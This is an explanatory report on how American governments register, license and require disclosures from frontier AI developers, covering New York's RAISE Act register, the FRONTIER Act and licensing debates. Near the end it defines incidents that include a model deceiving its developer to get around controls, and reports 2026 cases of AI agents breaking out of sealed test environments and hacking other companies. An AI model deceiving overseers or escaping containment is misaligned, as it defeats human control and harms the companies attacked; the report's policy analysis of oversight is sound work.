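# Registration and licensing of frontier AI developers: whom regulators can see

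## What do registration, licensing and disclosure rules let a regulator see?

Governments have long registered companies, food factories and medical devices, and licensed doctors, banks and airlines. In the 2020s several governments began to register the companies that build frontier models, and to debate whether to license them. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York opened a registration portal for large AI developers on 10 November 2026, and they have until 1 January 2027 to register.

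Registration, licensing and disclosure rules differ in how much they require of a company and how early a regulator learns of its plans. Their shared weakness is that nearly all of them rely on the company to identify itself.

### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. The size of a training run is usually measured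 by its total number of operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. New York law sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Fifty thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would take about 23 days to reach that threshold.

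Few firms can pay to develop a frontier AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Developers also have to pay for much more than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A regulator's task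 therefore looks easy at first, because there are few candidates and most are famous.

### What each rule asks of a developer

Suppose a company called Calder plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it internally for six months, and then sell access to it.

Registration is a duty to tell an authority who you are and what you do, normally without needing its approval. Calder submits its name, address, owners and a contact person. Some rules require this before training, others before release or shortly afterwards. Calder must keep the entry up to date while it trains and uses the model. After that, little happens unless it filed late or falsely and owes a penalty. The regulator gets an address and a person to contact, which can help with enforcement. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company must name an agent when it registers as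 a corporation, and that a lawsuit or an enforcement action begins with the delivery of papers to that agent.

A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity can begin, and that it can later withdraw. Calder now has to apply and wait for a decision. Its application includes evidence, for instance that it has protected the weights against theft and assessed the risks of the training run, and the authority can refuse it. The law might require one licence for training and another for release, an option that *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that American nuclear regulation similarly requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. During the licensed activity, Calder must report to the authority, admit its inspectors and keep to the licence's conditions.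 If the authority withdraws the licence, Calder breaks the law by continuing, even if its model has harmed nobody.

McKernon and colleagues contrast licensing with mandatory standards, which are rules on how to conduct an activity. An authority may enforce a standard only once a product is in use, whereas a licensing scheme determines beforehand who may take part. Under licensing, officials learn of Calder's project while it is still a plan, and they can ask for evidence before granting a licence. However, licensing does not reveal developers who never apply.

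Disclosure rules require developers to hand over or publish specified information, and they can exist without a register. Before Calder sells access, it might have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and test results. During the six months when only its staff use the model, it might have to send the authority periodic summaries of the risks. After release, it would have to report serious incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers disclosure through public documents, such as the system cards that developers publish about their models, and through private periodic reports to regulators. Outsiders can check only the public documents.

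A disclosure duty can also cover more developers than a registration requirement does. In New York, frontier developers generally must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones, with revenue above $500 million, must register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Officials may therefore not know that a smaller developer exists, even though it must report incidents to them.

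There is no sharp line between these duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a possible path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later have to add a risk assessment, and may in time need approval before they start. Calder's paperwork might change little between the last two steps, but at the last one an official could refuse permission. New York does not go as far as requiring approval. Its statute, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, but sets no safety test that the filing has to pass.

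### What goes on a register, and who may read it

An entry can describe a company, a model, a training run or a data centre, and a regulator misses different things in each case.

A register of companies is the simplest kind to keep. Officials learn who owns a company like Calder and whom to call, but not how many models it has trained. To deal with this gap, the US Food and Drug Administration has medical device makers both register their establishments and list their devices.

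A register of models can hold far more. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers enter each model's size, the computing and data used to make it, any test results and a plain description of what it does. Somebody then has to decide what counts as one model, because developers release many variants of the same base. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. McKernon and colleagues would group variants into families and ask for current information only on the most capable members. Their proposal also doesn't require registration until public deployment, so Calder's model would do six months of work inside the company before any official had to know that it existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know especially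 little about systems used internally.

Notice of a training run comes earlier and covers models that the developer never releases, but it depends on the developer's own forecast of the run's size. It would probably also leave out most of OpenAI's computing, which Epoch AI estimates went to work other than the final training runs.

A register of data centres would show officials who could train a frontier model. Some developers own their chips and others rent them from specialised providers, so the company that operates a data centre may not be the one developing the model. Officials would therefore need the provider's customer records to learn who had trained one. The register would also give them something to inspect, because a data centre with fifty thousand chips stays in one place, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them.

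Some of the information developers file stays with the regulator, and some is shared or published. New York's office may pass incident reports and risk assessments on to other authorities, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported, and it will publish the names of the developers who have filed. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the location of a data centre or the results of a capability test could help a saboteur or a thief. The one exception is that anyone could look up whether a given developer has registered a given model. This exception matters because a customer, a rival or a journalist can notice a missing name only if the names are public.

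### Who is missing from a register

Most registers depend on developers to work out whether the law covers them and to file if it does, because officials do not start with a list of everyone who trains large models. The National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum on whether they are covered, setting out their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. The first to file will tend to be companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and a regulator could have named those companies without a register. McKernon and colleagues note that developers have reasons not to register, because filing takes time and may lead to further regulation.

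A developer may be missing from the register because the law exempts it, perhaps for having too little revenue or for being a university doing academic research. Regulators cannot make an exempt developer register unless the law changes.

A non-filer is a developer that has not registered although the law requires it to. Some non-filers hide, but others may have counted their operations differently than the regulator would, or may not have noticed that a new affiliate put them over the revenue threshold.

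Informal developers are people or loose groups who build or modify models without a company or other legal entity responsible for the work. Few could pay for a frontier training run, but one cheaper route to a capable model is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which researchers used as few as 1,000 examples for this, and adds that methods for spreading training over many machines have reduced the need for large central facilities. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can give near-frontier abilities to people who have no registered office and no agent to receive legal papers.

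Finally, a developer may be outside the state's jurisdiction. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. It therefore covers a foreign company that sells access there, and such a company is a non-filer if it ignores the register, even though it may be hard to fine. The law does not cover a company that trains and uses its model only abroad.

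A register's completeness is the share of developers required to register who appear on it. This share is hard to calculate because the number required to register is unknown. Suppose twelve developers are required to register and nine do. The register is 75 per cent complete, but officials who know of only ten of the twelve will believe it is 90 per cent complete. Outside estimates are of limited help. The first model Epoch AI identified as exceeding 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to about 80. These figures count models rather than companies, and they exclude any model its developer has never revealed.

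### Four questions for comparing registers

Registers with similarly worded rules can fill up at very different rates. Four questions help explain why, whether the register covers lobbyists, biological laboratories or AI developers.

1. What does registering give the registrant? It may bring the right to sell, a mark that customers look for, or nothing except a bill. McKernon and colleagues suggest a digital certificate and a logo that developers could show to users. In New York, large developers share the running costs of the office that oversees them.

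2. Who besides the regulator checks the register? Banks must verify who their customers are, and American pharmacies must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. Third parties with such a duty are gatekeepers. McKernon and colleagues would give it to businesses that use frontier models. A cloud company that rents out chips could do the same check earlier, before training starts.

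3. How easily can anyone notice unregistered activity? A model on sale has to attract customers and so draws attention to its maker. A training run does not, and neither does a model that only the developer's staff use. Members of the public may report suspected incidents to New York's office, but they can do so only after something has gone wrong in a place where they could see it.

4. What follows from being absent? The law may impose a single fine, a daily fine, a share of turnover or exclusion from the market. Britain's register of overseas entities combines a fixed penalty with a daily one that can run until the offender complies. McKernon and colleagues rank fines second and loss of customers first, on the ground that buyers who refuse unregistered models spare the state a large staff of inspectors. The argument is sound for a developer that lives by selling access to businesses. It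 has no grip on one that keeps its best model for its own use, since that developer has no sales to lose.

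## Why license or register AI developers, and what are the objections?

People who want to regulate AI disagree about how to treat a developer that keeps its best model for its own use. Some would require almost nothing of it until it releases a model. Others would require officials to approve its training run beforehand, or to approve the company itself. The most detailed proposals are American, and Congress has passed none of them.

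### Registers

Anderljung and colleagues argue for registration because a regulator who doesn't know who builds frontier models, or with what resources, may aim rules at the wrong companies or cause unforeseen harm. Registration and reporting are one of their three building blocks for regulation, alongside safety standards and the means to enforce them. They would also allow audits of companies and protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. Both measures matter because companies choose what to include in their filings.

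The legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly called in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models. A year later all three worked on the design by McKernon and colleagues, Hadfield as an author and the other two as collaborators. A developer would register a model's size, computing and training data, whether its weights are public, what hardware the developer used, how it protects the model and how it monitors the model after release. Twice a year it would confirm or correct the entry. The company should already have most of this information on file, and the proposal adds no licence or safety standard. The cut-off for registration would be set above every model released by September 2024, so developers would not have to document old models.

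McKernon and colleagues propose setting the fine for not registering as a percentage of annual turnover. A laboratory that sells nothing has no turnover, so its fine would be zero, and it could also ignore the threat of losing customers.

One comparison is the European Union's chemicals law, which combines registration with licensing. Suppliers must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and they need special authorisation for substances of high concern. The case for licensing AI developers likewise concerns a small group whose work might be unusually dangerous.

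### Licences for developers

Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing the models of the day might burden developers more than the risks justified. They would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules seem unable to control. For models that pose such risks, a licence required only at release might come too late, because thieves can take the weights before then, staff may already be using the model, and the company may not plan to release it at all, preferring to sell what the model helps it invent. There are precedents for stepping in before release, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need before anyone may test them.

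Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences could work. Microsoft would need one licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. The data-centre licence would probably do the most to show regulators who is developing frontier AI, because even a developer who applied for no licence would need many chips, and the owner of those chips would risk losing its own licence by supplying them.

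Smith also describes a simpler variant in which a company needs only one licence, at release, with conditions that cover how it trained the model. Officials might then learn of a training run only after it had ended, and a company that never released its model would never apply.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes, step by step, a stricter scheme based on approval regulation. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that the product is safe. The scheme is modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Calder, with its planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations, would first apply for permission to train, submitting details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow during training, and proof of its security measures.

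While the training ran under observation, Calder and the agency would draw up a list of requirements for release, and Calder would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, Calder would run the experiments and the agency would check the results. If Calder passed, it would receive a document setting the conditions for release and the safeguards it must maintain afterwards.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require developers of advanced models to hold a licence. According to *Certified Safe*, the conditions included risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, and the licensing authority could audit applicants. The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and bar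 any that refused to take part from releasing an advanced system.

### The proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed auditor, but developers themselves would not need a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it descends from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June.

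The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties in the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
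| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Registration; published safety framework; yearly outside audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

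To register, a large developer would give the Commerce Department its names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and the department would publish a list of those who had filed. A developer counts as large only if it meets the thresholds for both spending and earnings. Calder might earn less than $50 million while only its staff used the model, and it would then stay off the register even if it spent billions. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

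A large developer that trained or ran a frontier model without a current filing would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a leading system. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which a company would have more reason to fear.

The auditors who need licences are called "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. Commerce could license it only if it found every element of the plan adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if it seriously departed from the plan or if technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to act.

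The bill does contain one power to stop a developer, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

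Commerce's power to force a recall is brief and confined to emergencies, so *Certified Safe* overstates the reach of such a power when it argues that a regulator able to force a recall controls in practice what reaches the market, and is therefore an approval regulator in all but name. The power does depend on knowing who the developers are. An order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer, and it can apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to register, for which Commerce might have no address.

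The bill may change a lot before a vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has been reworking the text and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, work that can stay entirely inside a company.

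The July text would have barred states from imposing their own new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill as Trahan summarized it on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

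Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, would go much further by requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress itself to operate. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years. High-risk systems would also need testing in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

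Jayapal published the charter proposal as a framework on 1 October 2026 and has not introduced it as a bill. Because the charter would apply to the company instead of the model, officials could know of a developer before it trained anything. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear whether a hospital that adapts a model for its own use would need a charter, or how the rule would treat a group of volunteers with no company.

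### Barriers to entry

A licence can protect the companies that already hold one. Smith warns that sprawling rules could entrench a few powerful firms, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that even expert regulators can strengthen incumbents. This concern is greater because some supporters of licensing work for companies likely to hold licences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements. Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper did not represent their employers' views. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act.

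A licensing rule may be good even if it benefits established developers, so its cost to newcomers matters more than its supporters' motives. Application fees would be small compared with the price of a frontier training run, but waiting for approval could cost far more than the fees. An established developer can earn revenue from its last approved model while officials review the next one, whereas a new developer has to pay for chips and staff with no revenue.

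Supporters answer that thresholds spare small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to large investments in research lets smaller innovators spend their time building technology. Anderljung and colleagues would add subsidies for smaller organisations that do need a licence. Thresholds help a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but they do less for a laboratory about to cross the threshold, which is the kind of newcomer an incumbent has most reason to fear.

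The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duty, hiring a verifier, only on very large developers, which are the incumbents. Amuse on X worries that a shortage of verifiers could work like a ban. The bill partly addresses this by delaying the duty until at least a year after Commerce has licensed a verifier with capacity for a client. Congress's auditors would also report every year on barriers to becoming a verifier. Trahan's office describes no requirement that a verifier approve a model before release, so a slow report need not delay the release.

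The objection is weak against a register, because a newcomer names its owners, pays a fee and keeps working. No official can delay it while rivals move ahead.

### Can officials judge an application?

Smith observes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities and scarce in the federal government. Anderljung and colleagues say that a regulator who knows much less than the industry is more vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. They suggest rotating staff between roles and requiring officials to wait before working for those companies. These measures limit conflicts of interest but do not give regulators the expertise to interpret safety tests.

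Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation like the FDA's fits frontier AI badly. A drug has a fixed composition, but developers keep changing a model and others build on it, so it is hard to say what the product is. The possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to put reliable probabilities on them. Responsibility is also spread among the many parties who make, adapt and run a system. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright, and they expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to make it more workable.

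*Certified Safe* accepts much of this. It says the difficulty of proving a model safe is perhaps the most troubling obstacle to its own scheme, because a regulator would need a complete list of requirements and an experiment for each. It therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve their tests now, and policymakers to begin specifying what a model must satisfy before release. A computing threshold would help with the separate shortage of staff and money to examine applications, because the regulator would have few models to review.

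The history of drug approval is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that an agency can start with modest powers and gain stronger ones. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse a drug and could not verify whether it worked. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials for both safety and effectiveness. That change took a quarter of a century, though, and Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

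The FRONTIER Act would leave technical judgement to verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an advocacy group that championed the idea, says that competing verifiers could improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice.

Commerce would still have to decide whether each verifier's methods are adequate, which takes much of the same knowledge as examining a developer, though it would be comparing a few methods instead of examining every model. The standard is demanding because precautions are acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Revocation after a failure in the field is a poor safeguard when the failure is a catastrophe. The other grounds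 for revocation, such as obsolete methods, matter more, but they require officials who can tell when a method is obsolete.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues extend the objection to registers in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all need a definition of the regulated AI that catches neither too much nor too little, and an agency able to apply it. With a bad definition, a register makes some companies fill in a needless form and leaves others unknown, whereas a licence makes the first group stop work and wait. An official can check a name and an address without technical training, but would need some to tell whether a company had counted its operations correctly.

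### Permission to publish

American courts are hostile to prior restraint, the practice of making people get official permission before they speak. They have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not make a mathematician obtain a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case and never ruled on it. Source code is also an imperfect parallel to model weights, because programmers read code to learn from one another, while weights are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader.

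The objection is most serious for a licence to publish weights, because it requires permission to publish. A licence to run a data centre, or to sell access to a model, looks more like ordinary business regulation. Procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the censor bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court's decision be brief, and that the decision come promptly.

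The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act has some of these features. Its provisional orders expire within weeks, the Secretary must justify an order at an expedited hearing, and the developer can then go to federal court. A licence that an agency could withhold for months under a standard as broad as "safe" would be harder to defend.

A register raises a different problem, because it makes a company speak instead of stopping it. Requiring names and addresses rarely causes legal trouble, but requiring a company's opinions might. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. The more a register requires developers to give their views on what is dangerous, the more it resembles the law in that case.

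### Work that moves out of sight

A strict rule gives developers more reason to hide. *Certified Safe* lists several ways to cheat an approval scheme. A company could falsify its test results, secretly use the model internally, omit promised safeguards, or release a different model from the one officials approved. Each is more tempting if a refusal would waste a billion-dollar training run. A company could also move abroad, and the history of other licensed industries is the best evidence of how many would.

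Supporters of licensing can argue that it would make training without permission an offence in itself, so officials would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. They can also cite *Certified Safe*, which draws on work by Carpenter and others to argue that approval gives buyers confidence in a product and so encourages companies to come forward with safety information. Approval should therefore attract developers who sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, but it offers nothing to a developer who wants the model only for its own research. For that case, *Certified Safe* relies on better tracking of computing and stronger protection for whistleblowers, both of which would also help to find developers missing from a simple register.

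A company has little reason to avoid registering if that is the only requirement, since registration costs little and no official can refuse it. It has more reason when the same threshold triggers other duties. By registering under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would acknowledge that it also owes the public a safety framework and a yearly audit, with fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to provide them. A company unsure whether it had crossed the threshold would therefore risk much more than the registration fee by filing.

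## Which developers must register with or report to American states?

New York requires large frontier developers to register. California requires public documents and confidential reports from the same companies but has no comparable registration requirement, and Illinois will add a requirement for outside audits. There is no federal reporting duty, because the one President Biden created in 2023 lasted less than fifteen months.

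### The federal duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model whose abilities could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce set a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York later put into law. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, report who held the weights and how they protected them, and submit safety test results.

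The order also applied to anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster, whether or not they built models. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days at full speed. This threshold was high enough to miss some important sites, such as a data centre with half that power, which would take 23 days to reach 10^26 operations. Still, officials might learn of the largest projects from the cluster's owner even if the developer did not report. Neither New York nor California places a similar duty on cluster owners.

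Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents steer industry towards national defence and collect information about what it can produce. The Act let him impose a reporting duty quickly, but a later president could end it just as fast. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies had reported in confidence, so the scheme left no public list of developers. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary.

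### New York's section 1428

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature passed the following March. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendment introduced the computing and revenue thresholds, which are the same as California's. Section 1428 of the amended law covers the register.

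Under the section, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay its share of the scheme's costs. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law does not define "develop" or "operate".

Suppose Calder earned $600 million last year from older products. It trains its new model in Texas, and for six months only its own staff use it, some of them in Manhattan. Calder has not deployed the model, but its Manhattan staff are probably operating it in New York, so Calder should register before they start using it. If the training and staff were all in Texas, Calder would have no obligations in New York until it offered access there.

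The definitions also affect how early the office can hear from a developer. A company planning its first frontier model becomes a frontier developer only when training starts. It then counts even if the run is far from finished, as long as the company intends the run to pass 10^26 operations. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January. Biden's order also applied to plans, and had no revenue test.

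The disclosure statement is short. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, Calder would have to provide:

- its legal identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- a list of its principal owners
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must handle inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

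A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did at any time in the past five years. A beneficial owner is anyone who really holds the stake, even if the shares are in another name. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Few listed companies have such an owner, though a subsidiary would name its parent. The public loses little information through this higher threshold, because federal securities rules already require investors with more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves.

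Section 1428 does not require a developer to list its models, the computing it used or the data centres it trained them in. DIGIT, the office that keeps the register, could probably ask for some of this anyway, because a statement has to contain "all the information required by the office" and a separate section allows the office to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. A list of models would be a natural first addition, because a developer already has to renew its statement whenever a frontier model changes owner. Without such a list, Calder would have to report the sale of a model that the office might not know existed. Calder must also renew after any material change to what it reported, and otherwise every two years.

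Registrants pay for the scheme in proportionate shares, but the section does not specify whether the department should calculate these by revenue, by number of models or equally. Sharing the cost gives registrants a small reason to look out for companies that have not filed. If ten developers split an annual cost of $10 million equally, each would pay $1 million. If one failed to register, the other nine would each pay about $1.11 million. The extra $110,000 is a small sum for a company of this size, but its lawyers may still point out a rival's failure to register.

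The office's published list of filers must leave out the details of their contacts. The section does not settle whether anyone may see the rest of a disclosure statement. The law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore probably request Calder's list of owners, though the state's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would still apply.

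Section 1428 bans unregistered activity, but it does not create a licensing system, because the office has no power to reject a statement, or withdraw one later, because a model is dangerous. It also sets no waiting period, so Calder could file and start training the same day. The filing would be valid even if an official read Calder's safety framework that day and thought it worthless. New York's Department of Financial Services, which contains DIGIT, can turn away applicants for the licences it issues to virtual currency businesses, but section 1428 gives it no comparable power over AI developers. A company that fails to file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

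### The office and the register's first weeks

DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) started with very few staff of its own. On 21 September, seven weeks before registration opened, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state had hired Marc Gilman as deputy director. Gilman, a technology lawyer, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. According to WRFA, staff from elsewhere in the department who knew technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and more full-time employees were due to join them.

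The RAISE Act sets neither a headcount nor a budget for DIGIT. The New York Department of Financial Services has built up a specialist team before; in legislative testimony, its head described tripling the number of people who regulate virtual currency. Checking a dozen short statements will not take many people. Finding developers that should have filed a statement but didn't is harder, and requires staff who can estimate the size of a training run from outside the company.

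To register, a company creates an account on the portal, confirms that the person filing is authorized to act for it, and submits its statement. News reports and law firms' notes from November named companies that would have to register, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not name any that had registered. The law sets no date for the first public list. Companies had until 1 January to file, so an empty or short list in November would be weak evidence of how many will comply.

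A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act: OpenAI, Anthropic must register* (2026). Under the law, DIGIT can impose the daily penalty for a missing statement, while the Attorney General can sue large developers over other failures, such as an unreported incident, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

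On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new team for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identified its incoming leader as Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still looking for lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), which described it as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country devoted entirely to AI.

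Finding missing developers will be only a small part of the unit's work. It will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, data security and AI-generated performers and, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), give technical help to investigations across the Attorney General's office. The other laws cover many more companies than the RAISE Act does, and consumers are more likely to complain about a chatbot than about a training run.

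On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may leave a gap. The centre may help officials judge a model already on sale, but it is unlikely to find one that a company uses only internally.

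### What developers report in New York and California

Besides its register, New York has other reporting duties, some of which apply to frontier developers too small to register. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and manage the risks of internal use.

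The incident reports cover less than their name suggests. In New York, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or injury results
2. a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

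A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If thieves copied Calder's weights and hurt nobody, Calder would normally not have to report the theft. Spangler describes several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under New York's definition, a developer would have to report such a breakout only if someone was hurt, the harm was catastrophic, or the agent had deceived its developer in the way described above.

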